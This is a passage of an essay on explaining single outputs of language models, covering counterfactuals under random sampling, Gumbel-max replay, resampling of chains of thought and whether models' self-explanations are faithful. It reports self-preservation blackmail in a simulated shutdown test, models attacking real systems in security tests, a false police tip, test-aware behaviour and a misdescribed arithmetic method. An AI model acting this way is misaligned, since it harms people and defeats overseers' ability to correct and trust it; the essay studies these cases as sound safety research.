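This is an argument for recurrence, and it resembles Kitcher's view that science explains by reusing the same patterns. A circuit is worthwhile only if it covers many outputs. Similarly, ARC accepts a lookup table as a good enough explanation of facts that a network has memorised, if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. For one exam answer, the lookup table has a single line, "for this question, A".

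### Paying for the search instead

A defender of query circuits can reply that nobody needs to list the connections. "Score every connection on this question and keep the top 390" is a short instruction, and anyone who follows it with the same model and scoring method will get the same circuit. On this view, only the length of the procedure counts, and the same procedure applies to every question.

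ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) gives this reply some support. It explains a network with ten parameters that picks out the smaller of two numbers. Rewriting the network in a standard form adds no bits to the explanation, because that step would be the same whatever the parameters were. Checking the signs and sizes of particular values adds about 40 bits, because those checks could have come out differently.

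But a search for a query circuit depends on the model's parameters throughout. ARC adds bits for any calculation with a surprising result, and it seems surprising that the top 390 connections favour option A. If nobody could have predicted that without running the circuit, it should add about as many bits as the 2 it was supposed to explain. Best-of-N sampling also involves choosing among circuits. Naming the winner among ten takes about 3.3 bits, and a rule that picks it automatically needs the model's own answer first.

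Running the whole model is a procedure that is even shorter to describe, and it always gives the right answer. If procedures were judged only by their length, the full arithmetic would beat every circuit. The reply removes the 3,000-bit penalty, but the circuit must then be preferable for some reason other than brevity.

The reply does establish that the recurring part need not be the circuit. If one short procedure finds a small, faithful circuit for each of thousands of questions, that is a general fact about the model, even if no two questions use the same circuit.

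Surprise accounting also measures how much an explanation compresses, which may not be what the person asking cares about. A doctor reading the model's answer about the sarcoidosis patient may want to know whether the answer depended on the pain on weight-bearing. A researcher can test that by removing the phrase and running the model again, and the result is informative even if it saves no bits.

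## "Blue": explaining an answer that was drawn at random

If the software picks tokens without a random draw, a researcher can see whether a phrase in a prompt mattered by removing it and running the model again. With sampling, the second run uses a new draw as well as a new prompt, and either could have changed the answer. Beckers's *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* examines what it means to say that a model "would have" answered differently when its answers are sampled.

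In Beckers's example, someone asks a model for its favourite colour and it replies "Blue". We can't go back and ask for its favourite food on that same occasion instead, so the obvious substitute is to ask now. Everyone agrees that this works at temperature zero. They disagree about whether it works with sampling, because it is unclear whether "the same occasion" includes the same random draw.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

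The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The medical questions below follow *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey.

| Level | Medical question | Question about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | What does this symptom suggest about the disease? | Do prompts that mention the sea tend to get the answer "Blue"? |
| Intervention (doing) | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? | If I mention the sea, how often will the model answer "Blue"? |
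| Counterfactual (imagining) | Did the aspirin stop my headache? | The model answered "Blue" to this prompt. Would it have done so if the prompt had mentioned the sea? |

Evidence at one level does not generally settle a question at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply this to neural network research in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Reading the sentiment of a text from a model's internal activity supports only a claim about association. If a researcher replaces the activity of one attention head in the John-and-Mary task and the model's answer changes, the result supports a claim about intervention, but only for the conditions tested. It does not show that the model needed the head, since other heads might have performed the same function.

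Their example of a counterfactual concerns a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Would it have written "Rome" if its fifth layer had been in the state that "The Colosseum is in" produces? Pearl's method for answering such a question has three steps:

1. Use the record of the actual run to infer any hidden factors that shaped it.
2. Change one thing, here the activity of the fifth layer.
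3. Calculate the rest with the hidden factors as they were.

According to Joshi and colleagues, researchers usually perform only the second step but describe their results as if they had performed all three. Even a sound counterfactual would apply only to this one run and would not show that the fifth layer stores locations in general.

For a single forward pass, the full method seems less demanding than it sounds. An exact rerun leaves no hidden factors to infer, so rerunning the pass with one change carries out all three steps. But the random draw is a hidden factor, and a rerun does not preserve it unless somebody saved it.

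Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for each claim. In 53.5 percent of cases, a reader could take the wording to claim more than the method supports, for instance because the paper called its result "the circuit". The figure falls to 47 percent if we leave out cases that rest only on such conventional phrases. Language models rated the claims and agreed with one another only moderately, so the figures are rough. They also concern only the papers' wording, not whether the findings are true.

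### True chance

Beckers prefers to treat each token as a truly random event, like the toss of a weighted coin. What happened then shows only that these circumstances led to this result. The prompt is part of the circumstances of every token in the answer, so a different prompt calls for a new toss. Beckers calls this the simple semantics, where "semantics" means an account of what such claims mean. If the model gave answer y to prompt x, the probability that it would have given answer y* to a different prompt x* is:

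P(y* to x*, given that it answered y to x) = P(y* to x*)

The actual answer, y, appears on the left but not on the right, so knowing it doesn't help predict the answer to another prompt. Anyone with access to the model can find out what it would have said by running the other prompt many times and counting the answers. Pearl's three levels therefore give the same numbers for changes to the prompt, although their questions still differ in meaning.

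This conflicts with a common way of talking. Someone who declined to bet on a coin that landed heads may say, "If I had bet on heads, I would have won." The speaker imagines a different bet but the same toss. But a bet doesn't affect the coin, whereas a prompt affects the probability of every token that follows.

### The generator and its seed

A more literal model of the draw includes the random number generator and its seed, which might be the time of day. To hold chance constant, a researcher would reuse the same random number with the altered prompt.

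The result can depend on the order in which the software lists the tokens, which has nothing to do with colours or with the question. Suppose the model gives Green a probability of 0.3, Blue 0.4 and Red 0.3, and an altered prompt changes these to 0.1, 0.55 and 0.35. If the software lists the colours in that order, Blue covers draws from 0.3 to 0.7 for the original prompt and from 0.1 to 0.65 for the altered one. A draw of 0.68 then gives "Blue" for the original prompt and "Red" for the altered one, even though Blue has become more probable and extended its lead over Red. If the software listed Blue first, any draw that gave "Blue" for the original prompt would also give it for the altered one.

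Beckers has a similar worry about seeds. Suppose the software uses the time as its seed and someone runs a prompt on a Tuesday. On the literal model, "What would it have said to another prompt?" can have a different answer from "What would it have said to another prompt on Wednesday?", though few people who ask the first question care about the day.

Reusing the seed can also fail to reproduce the original random draws. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) consider changing an answer partway through, such as by replacing "blue" with "purple", and letting the model continue. Restarting from the same seed at that point would give the next token the first random number in the sequence instead of the later one it originally received. They therefore save the random number generator's state at every token.

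### Gumbel-max

Chatzi and colleagues combine this with a different way of drawing tokens, known as Gumbel-max. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, independently proposed the same approach. Instead of drawing one random number for each position in the text, the software draws one for every token in the vocabulary. It adds each number to the natural logarithm of that token's probability and picks the highest total:

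chosen token = the token with the largest value of (ln probability + noise)

The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution. Software can generate it by calculating −ln(−ln u), where u is an ordinary random number between 0 and 1. With this noise, each token is chosen with exactly its assigned probability. The noise values now contain all the randomness, so researchers can save them and reuse them with a changed prompt. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes using this method to generate altered versions of students' writing.

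Suppose a model can answer only "Blue" or "Red". The probability of "Blue" is 0.6 with the first prompt and 0.8 with an altered prompt that mentions the sea. The software ran the first prompt and drew "Blue". On the simple semantics, the model would have answered "Blue" to the altered prompt with a probability of 0.8, whereas with Gumbel-max it would certainly have done so.

Changing the prompt raises Blue's total by ln(0.8 ÷ 0.6), or 0.29, and lowers Red's by ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2), or 0.69, while the noise stays the same. Blue was already ahead, so it is certain to stay ahead, whatever the noise was. If the software had drawn "Red", Red would have been ahead by an unknown margin, and the change would have put Blue ahead half the time.

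| Answer to the first prompt | Probability of "Blue" for the altered prompt, simple semantics | The same, Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|
| "Blue" (60% of runs) | 0.8 | 1 |
| "Red" (40% of runs) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| All runs together | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Both methods give 0.8 overall, so counting answers to the two prompts cannot distinguish them. Ravfogel and colleagues note more generally that two ways of sampling can produce identical probabilities but imply different counterfactuals. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that with Gumbel-max, knowing which token came up always raises its probability in the altered case. Here, drawing "Red" the first time raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.5.

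This bias follows a rule called counterfactual stability. A different token can replace the actual one only if the change multiplies the different token's probability by a larger factor than the actual token's. Mentioning the sea multiplies Blue's probability by 1.33 and Red's by 0.5, so Red cannot replace Blue.

The case for choosing Gumbel-max rests partly on a 1927 theory of choice by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In this theory, each option has a fixed value plus a random fluctuation, and people pick the option with the highest total at the time. Ravfogel and colleagues show that if tokens are chosen this way, with independent fluctuations from the same distribution, only Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax probabilities for three or more tokens. But they describe their use of Thurstone as an appeal to precedent, and other samplers also satisfy counterfactual stability. Replaying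 the noise shows what a company's software would have done only if that software draws tokens by Gumbel-max; otherwise, it shows what a different sampler would have done.

### Replaying the luck

Replay does let researchers compare texts that differ little apart from the change they made. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about Captain Lyra, who searches for a golden island and ends up alone. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence. With new random draws, the story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original noise, it stayed the same until Maeve found the island, but then she wished for her lost love and got him back. Changing the name had altered the probabilities enough to change the ending.

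They also had the model invent census records for 114 people. The median income was the same for men and women. When they changed each person's sex and reran the model with the same random noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. New random draws could also reveal such an effect, but chance differences between runs would make it harder to see without more records.

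Researchers can apply the method even if nobody saved the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues start from a finished text and the model's probabilities. For each token in the text, they draw a plausible winning total, then lower totals for the other candidate tokens. This gives noise values that could have produced the text, though not necessarily the ones that did.

They used this to check a technique for editing facts in a model's weights. They edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then replayed 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. Only 54.6 percent of the new versions mentioned Rome. Some also changed other details. In one, the museum's founding moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope. Once one token changes, all later tokens have a different context, so some of these changes may come from the new wording rather than directly from the edit.

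### When similarity gets in the way

Beckers accepts that a bias towards similar answers has its uses but thinks it is wrong for explanation. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change in the input that leads to a very different output, and so points to something that mattered. A method that favours the original answer makes such changes harder to find. Suppose an altered prompt lowered the probability of "Blue" from 0.6 to 0.5. The simple semantics would give "Red" a probability of 0.5. Gumbel-max, which takes into account that the software originally drew "Blue", would give "Red" a probability of only one in six.

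Beckers illustrates the bias with a model that picks a number from 1 to 1,000 uniformly at random, whichever of two prompts it receives. If it picks 1 for one prompt, the simple semantics still treats every number as equally likely had it received the other prompt, whereas counterfactual stability makes 1 certain.

Gumbel-max adds a further bias. In another of Beckers's examples, adapted here to colours, Blue has a probability of 0.4 and Green and Red have 0.3 each. The software draws "Blue". Under a second prompt, Blue is ruled out, Green has a probability of 0.4 and Red has 0.6. Stability allows either colour, but Gumbel-max raises Red to 0.65 and lowers Green to 0.35. Beckers objects that nothing about the original answer justifies this shift.

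The example with 1,000 numbers is also a problem for Beckers. Switching prompts didn't change the probabilities, yet on the simple semantics the model would have picked a different number 99.9 percent of the time. The switch would therefore count as a small change that probably leads to a very different answer, although it had no effect. Beckers suggests counting only answers that are at least as probable with the new prompt as the actual answer was with the old one, but all 1,000 numbers pass that test. Comparing the probabilities for the two prompts instead of the answers avoids the problem, but it explains the probability of an answer rather than the answer itself.

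### What explains "Blue"?

Some people would accept that limit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would try to explain the probability of 0.6. An account of how the forward pass produces that probability may also apply to other questions about colours, but it would fit equally well if the software had drawn "Red". It explains why the model said "Blue" rather than "Tuesday", which had almost no chance, but not why it said "Blue" rather than "Red".

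The seed can explain that contrast because it determined a number that fell in the range for "Blue". An engineer who has the seed can rerun the software to confirm this, then try other seeds to see whether the answer changes. The explanation resembles Glennan's account of Barthes's death, because the generator and the forward pass each work in a regular way, but only the timing of the request paired this particular number with this forward pass.

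It also raises Glennan's question of grain. Changing the seed slightly can produce an unrelated number, so no useful generalisation links seeds to colours. A simple generalisation does link the number to the colour. If the software lists Blue first, any draw below 0.6 gives "Blue". An explanation that stops at the number is therefore more informative than one that goes back to the seed. Neither explains why Blue had the larger range, which is what most people asking about the model want to know.

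A third position is that nothing explains why "Blue" came up rather than "Red". That would be correct if the software took its numbers from a truly random physical process. With an ordinary random number generator, nothing in the network explains the choice, but the whole system does, because the seed and the generator together determined which word was drawn. This position can also suggest that the prompt had no influence on the answer, when mentioning the sea would have halved the chance of "Red".

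A customer without the seed cannot trace the draw, but can estimate the 0.6 probability by asking the same question a few hundred times.

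## A simulated blackmail: rerunning the reasoning behind one decision

Producing "Blue" took a single random draw, but a reasoning model takes many before it reaches a decision, because it first writes out its working, called a chain of thought. The chain of thought often contains sentences that read like reasons, and reruns can help show whether those sentences affected what the model did next.

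In a safety test that Anthropic published in 2025, a model plays Alex, an AI agent that handles email at a fictional consulting firm. The emails reveal that in about seven minutes, at 5 p.m., the firm will wipe Alex and install another system. They also reveal that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the wipe and the only person who can call it off, is having an affair. Some models then email Kyle and threaten to expose him. Along the way they may write things like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

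The obvious explanation is that the model blackmailed Kyle to save itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning affected its decision.

### A hundred reruns per sentence

They collected 20 chains of thought that had ended in blackmail from each of four openly available reasoning models. At each sentence in a chain, they restarted the model 100 times with new random draws, which is the kind of counterfactual Beckers prefers. A language model sorted the results into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. *Thought Anchors* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, had used this method, called resampling, to find which steps in a chain of thought matter.

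To measure a sentence's counterfactual importance, Macar and colleagues compare two sets of reruns. In one set, the original sentence stays in place. In the other, the model has written something else at that point, and software rates its meaning as different enough from the original. The formula is a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities:

importance = sum over all outcomes of P × ln(P ÷ Q)

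For each outcome, P is the fraction of reruns with a different sentence that end in it, and Q is the fraction of reruns with the original sentence that do. Suppose blackmail and no blackmail are the only outcomes.

| Blackmail with the original sentence | Blackmail with a different sentence | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 0.22 |
| 80% | 77% | 0.003 |
| 80% | 78% | 0.001 |
| 80% | 83% | 0.003 |

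As the bottom row shows, the measure ignores whether the sentence made blackmail more or less likely.

After a sentence is replaced, the model often writes the same idea again a few lines later. The researchers therefore search the rest of each new chain for sentences similar in meaning to the one they removed. If they find one, they restart the model from that point, and they repeat this until the idea no longer appears. The number of rounds this takes is the sentence's resilience. They then recalculate the sentence's importance using only the reruns in which the idea never reappeared.

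Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience of any category in all four models, and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their recalculated importance was 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to two or three percentage points in the example above. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one that began "The most direct approach would be to send Kyle an email", scored higher. Before the recalculation, all the categories looked about equally important. Macar and colleagues conclude that the decision seems to come from noticing the leverage over Kyle and planning how to use it, while the sentences about survival are closer to rationalisations.

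These figures are averages for a category of sentences, but someone asking about one run may care about a single sentence. A hundred reruns are too few to detect a three-point change for one sentence, because chance alone typically shifts a rate of 80 percent by about four points. An average can also hide exceptions. If one sentence in a hundred had an importance of 0.22 and the rest had none, the average would be about 0.002. The result is therefore good evidence that sentences about survival seldom matter, but weaker evidence that a particular one didn't.

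### The sentence and the threat

Removing a sentence about survival leaves the emails about the wipe in the prompt. A model could respond to that threat without ever writing about it, so the experiment tests the effect of the sentence, not the threat. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are "black-box" and that the result does not settle whether self-preservation plays a part. They still count the result as evidence, because a model working through a complex situation often has to write down its goals and conclusions to use them later.

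Anthropic examined the internal activity of an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it played the same role. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* reports that the researchers found a pattern of activity they labelled "desperation", which rose under pressure and made blackmail more likely. This was a different model, so the finding doesn't contradict the resampling result. But it shows how pressure could affect a decision whether or not the model writes about survival.

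Anthropic also believes the blackmail originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic says its newer models no longer behave this way. This would explain why the models had the tendency at all, and it could be true even if no sentence about survival in their reasoning ever changed an outcome.

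The positive finding about plans also explains only part of the decision. "It threatened Kyle because it had written a plan to threaten Kyle" explains why the model didn't drop the idea at the last moment, but not why it wrote the plan.

### The model's own words and other people's

Many earlier experiments changed a chain of thought by inserting a new sentence. Macar and colleagues compared this with letting the model write the sentence itself. They wanted to add sentences that might prevent blackmail, such as ones expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. They wrote some of the inserted sentences by hand and took others from different models' chains or from the same model's chains on other runs. For comparison, they had the model generate a batch of possible next sentences at the chosen point and kept those closest to the intended meaning.

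The sentences from elsewhere changed the rate of blackmail very little on average. The model's own sentences had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail. A second scenario, in which the model might expose private information as a whistleblower, gave similar results.

The text immediately after the insertion shows a smaller difference. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24.5 percent of the handwritten sentences and 11.4 percent of its own. It changed its plan about equally often, after 64.7 percent of the handwritten sentences and 67.4 percent of its own. The advantage of the model's own sentences may therefore be that the new plan lasts. Macar and colleagues observed that models often quickly overwrote text they had not written.

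A model has no separate record of who wrote a sentence, since each forward pass receives only the text. Any difference in how it treats its own sentences and inserted ones must come from the wording and how well it fits what came before. Someone who edits a chain of thought by hand to explain a decision may learn how the model handles an odd interruption that wasn't in the original run. The strong interventions in the Dallas experiments carried a similar risk.

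Resampling has the opposite limitation, because it can test only alternatives that had a reasonable chance of occurring on that occasion. If the model almost never writes a sentence expressing doubt at a certain point, there will be none to select. This restriction seems more of a strength than a weakness for explaining what happened, but it makes the method less useful for finding out what would have stopped a model that was very likely to choose blackmail.

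### From many reruns back to one run

Macar and colleagues argue that a single chain of thought is "fundamentally inadequate" for understanding what caused a decision. A reader of one chain can see the order of its sentences but not which ones affected the decision.

In another of their experiments, a small model, Qwen3-8B, decided whether to interview people for an IT job. It rejected the candidate 99 percent of the time when it wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", but that sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified did have an effect. The researchers generated 500 reasoning chains for each version of a résumé, reran the model once from each sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. Sentences in the same group tended to have similar effects in different chains, so the reasons recur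 across chains when sentences are grouped by meaning.

A distribution of outcomes can show what usually drives a decision, but the person asking may want to know why this run went as it did. Reruns can address that too if they start from points within the run. Suppose reruns of one chain gave the following results.

| What the model has written so far | Reruns that end in blackmail | Change |
|---|---|---|
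| Nothing | 30% | |
| "They will wipe me at 5." | 31% | +1 |
| "Kyle is hiding an affair." | 45% | +14 |
| "I could email him about it." | 85% | +40 |
| The finished threat | 100% | +15 |

The 30 percent reflects this model's general tendency to blackmail with this prompt, while the changes in probability are specific to this run, because each depends on the exact text the model had produced by then. The changes always add up to the difference between the starting probability and the outcome, here 70 points. The best short explanation of why this run ended in blackmail, when most do not, is that the model had the idea of emailing Kyle. The researchers can restart the run from any point, which Gould could only imagine doing with evolution.

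The thesis holds for the evidence, since nobody could work out these percentages by reading the chain once. But that doesn't mean only the distribution can be explained. Glennan needed to know about other trucks, but he still explained a single collision. Here the evidence is even closer to the event, because the other runs are branches of the same run.

The table leaves out how likely the model was to write "I could email him about it" in the first place. If the chance was only one in five, then a random draw is part of the explanation. The reruns also don't show how the forward pass turns that sentence into a high probability of blackmail. Finding that out would take the kind of tracing that researchers did for Dallas.

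Some runs also lack a turning point. Macar and colleagues gave a model exam questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and picked out chains of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied each chain into a prompt without the hint, one sentence at a time, and resampled the rest 100 times after each addition. Across 40 questions, the share of reruns that gave the wrong answer usually rose gradually. In those cases no single sentence explains the answer, because a series of sentences each made it slightly more likely.

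A run may also turn out differently from most of its branches. In September 2026, Anthropic published an investigation of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. One model stopped its attack as soon as it realised the systems were real. In most reruns it carried on, so Anthropic said the original result may have been "a lucky outcome".

The model may still have stopped because of what it had realised. Craver and Kaiser would accept this explanation however rare the outcome, but Glennan requires the outcome to be likely, which would count against it. The reruns matter more than the original run to someone deciding whether to trust the model. As evidence about why the attack stopped that day, they mainly show that the realisation was not enough by itself.

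### Behaviour first?

If one chain of thought is too little evidence, perhaps researchers should start with behaviour across many situations. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue for this in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They say that attempts to find beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models produce findings too fragile to show whether people can trust a model. For example, one program learned to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true, but it failed on negated statements.

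They also doubt that such programs can distinguish believing something from accepting it for practical purposes. A defence lawyer may act on a client's innocence without believing in it. To tell the two apart, we would look at the lawyer's behaviour in different circumstances, changing what is at stake and seeing whether the lawyer still treats the client as innocent.

Friedman and Duede draw a parallel from neuroscience. Some fish find objects in the dark by producing an electric field, and adjust their signals when another fish's field interferes. Researchers mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that broad signals were mostly communication, while narrow ones came from prey. They then tried narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

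In the blackmail test, this approach would mean changing the scenario. A researcher could keep the affair but remove the wipe, or let Alex learn of the affair when nothing is at stake. If Alex still made threats without the wipe, self-preservation could not be necessary for them. The resampling experiments kept the same emails, and Macar and colleagues list reliance on specific prompts as a limitation.

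But Friedman and Duede study what a model is like in general. Their method might show that a model tends to make threats when it faces replacement and has leverage over someone. We could then treat one act of blackmail as an instance of a type, as Andersen recommends, but we still wouldn't know whether this run produced the blackmail in the usual way, because the same behaviour can have different causes, as with Christiano's vault.

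The best reply to them is that behaviour in tests may not be representative either. Anthropic chose not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of tests that included blackmail, because the model often wrote that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic suspected that the model also recognised the tests when it didn't write this. Running the same tests many more times would not solve this problem, but evidence from inside the model might.

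Anthropic now looks for such evidence. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, it found internal signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a specific choice. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Measuring that would require comparing behaviour with and without the awareness, so behavioural evidence is still needed alongside the internal evidence. Friedman and Duede would presumably agree, since they want to combine the two kinds of evidence and object mainly to starting with the internals.

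Their worry about fragility also matters less for a single output. A program that detects truth has to work on new sentences, but a claim that one component changed one answer only has to be true of that forward pass. The worry applies again when someone labels the component "desperation" or "Texas", because the label depends on how the component behaves with other texts.

### A false tip to the police

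On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on several kinds of real incidents. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

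Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the details. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips about the murder. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

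Anthropic explained that the model's instructions had told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. It also said the model "appears to have only been producing example content for the task", without trying to mislead anyone for some purpose. Anthropic added that its view may change with further analysis. It attributed most of the other incidents in the report to "persistence", meaning working around a restriction instead of stopping, but that label fits this case poorly because no restriction blocked the model.

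The gap in the instructions helps explain why the model submitted the form instead of only filling it in. The idea of example content helps explain why it invented a sighting rather than writing "test". Neither part of the explanation describes anything inside the network, and the second depends on a judgement about what the model was trying to do.

Anthropic has had to revise a similar judgement before. In July it concluded that the models in the security incidents believed they were attacking a simulation, because they repeatedly wrote this. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. When it reran one transcript with clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that they might be, but continued much as before. It mostly stopped only when it was told unambiguously that the systems were real.

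Neither Bot Mutiny nor Fortune mentions any attempt to reproduce the tip. Anthropic did test new blocking tools against the incidents in its report, and the tools blocked them all. That test shows the tools would catch such an act, but it doesn't explain why the model did it.

It would be useful to know how often the model submits false tips, because a single one could be something it does on most pages with a tip form or something it would do once in ten thousand tries. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs of a security test by the UK AI Security Institute. Those actions were therefore not a fluke, at least under the conditions of that test.

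Anthropic's explanation also implies a counterfactual that reruns could test. According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, the company thinks clearer limits might have prevented some of the failures. With a saved copy of the police page, a researcher could restart the run just before the model filled in the form, a hundred times with the original instructions and a hundred times with a ban on submitting forms. If the model kept inventing a sighting but stopped sending it, the gap in the instructions would explain the submission but not the invented sighting.

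## 36 + 59: when the model explains itself

Asking a model why it gave an answer takes much less computation than rerunning it a hundred times. A chain of thought can help produce an answer, but an explanation written afterward cannot, so its value depends on whether it accurately describes how the model produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues could check Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 because they had traced the calculation with an attribution graph.

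### Two paths to 95

In the graph, the model works on the sum in two ways at once. One path estimates the sum's rough size, using a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The model seems to have memorised the sums of single digits, as many people have. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so the two paths together give the right answer.

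When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1, then added the tens". The researchers also traced the "95" in this longer conversation and found the same features, so the model had not switched to carrying.

The last-digit feature is also active outside explicit sums. In one table of astronomical measurements, a period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to end in 5. The feature also helped the model complete the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Replacing it with a feature for two numbers ending in 9 changed the model's prediction from 1995 to 1998. The feature does the same job for very different inputs, so this is a recurring mechanism, but the model's explanation did not include it.

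### Correct arithmetic, wrong history

The model's reply is a sound proof that the answer is 95, and it would correctly predict the answers to other sums. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, it has behavioural faithfulness but not explanatory faithfulness. Part of it roughly matches the model's computation, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but nothing in the graph corresponds to the carried 1.

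This matters to someone who asks why the model wrote 95 rather than 85. According to the reply, the model wrote 95 because it carried the ten, but the graph suggests that it wrote 95 because its estimate of 92 is closer to 95 than to 85. The last-digit path explains a different contrast, such as why the model wrote 95 rather than 94.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through weight adjustments that made its answers more accurate, and these two processes can lead to different methods.

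This example covers one sum, one model and one request for a brief answer. It shows that a fluent explanation with correct arithmetic can misdescribe the model's calculation, but not how often that happens. The request was also ambiguous, because "How did you get that?" can mean "Show me that it's right."

Other models may not carry the 1 either. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that in a wide range of models, separate groups of neurons produce the digits of a result in parallel. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) includes a search for a carried 1 inside a language model. The search seemed to succeed at first, but in those test examples the carry always coincided with a particular change in the tens digit. The search failed completely on random examples.

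### Can a later run report on an earlier one?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that replies like the one about carrying are not explanations. To write one, the model just runs again and predicts text that suits the request. To explain the first answer, it would need facts about the activity, weights or training data behind that answer, and Sarkar holds that it has no access to them. He calls such replies "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe. He gives the example of lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether court cases it had cited were real. ChatGPT said they were, but it had made them up.

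The addition case fits this argument, but the claim about access is too strong. When a transformer writes an explanation, its attention heads can draw on its activity at earlier tokens, including those where it worked out 95. It could therefore base its explanation on that activity, and only experiments can show whether it does. In a summary of a July 2026 paper, relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic writes that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on, "atop a much larger volume of automatic processing". If addition is part of that automatic processing, the model's explanation must have come from somewhere else.

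Sarkar accepts that a reply can be useful without describing a mechanism. Someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula usually needs to know how the formula works, not how the model came up with it. *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2024) gives the example of a person who explains 12 ÷ 4 by describing a pizza shared among four people. This explanation helps the listener, although the speaker probably didn't work out the answer that way.

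Three people rated GPT-4's responses to 200 instructions. At least two raters found an explanation in 137 of them. By the same standard, 86 of those explanations contained illustrations such as examples, and none was misleading. But the raters could see only the text and not the calculation behind it, so an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing people find it, is weak evidence of its faithfulness.

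### Training a model to describe itself

If ordinary training doesn't reward accurate self-description, researchers can add training that does. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave the model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint, such as "Hint: A". They ran each question with and without the hint, then trained a copy of Qwen to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer, and to what.

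In a second experiment, they replaced part of the model's activity on "Paris is the capital of" with activity from "Rome is the capital of". The copy had to predict whether the model would still answer "France" and, if not, what it would answer instead. The table gives the share of predictions that were right on both points.

| Model making the prediction | Removing a hint | Replacing internal activity |
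|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained to explain Qwen | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama, trained to explain Qwen | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen without this training | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Half of the replacements left the answer unchanged, so always predicting "no change" would get that part right half the time. The results for hints are more impressive. They are also closer to what users want to know, because a model that followed a hint often fails to mention it.

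Li and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged access to their own workings. But in a third task, describing the inputs that activate Llama-3.1-8B's features, the older Llama-3-8B did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. The advantage may therefore come from having similar internal activity rather than from being the same model. The trained copy may also predict a hint's effect by working out the question without the hint, rather than by detecting its influence. The prediction would be correct, but it would not describe what happened in the original run.

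### Putting internal activity into words

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about another model's internal activity. They recorded that activity as lists of numbers and inserted it into a copy of the model, with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They trained the copy, which they call an activation oracle, on about a million examples with known answers.

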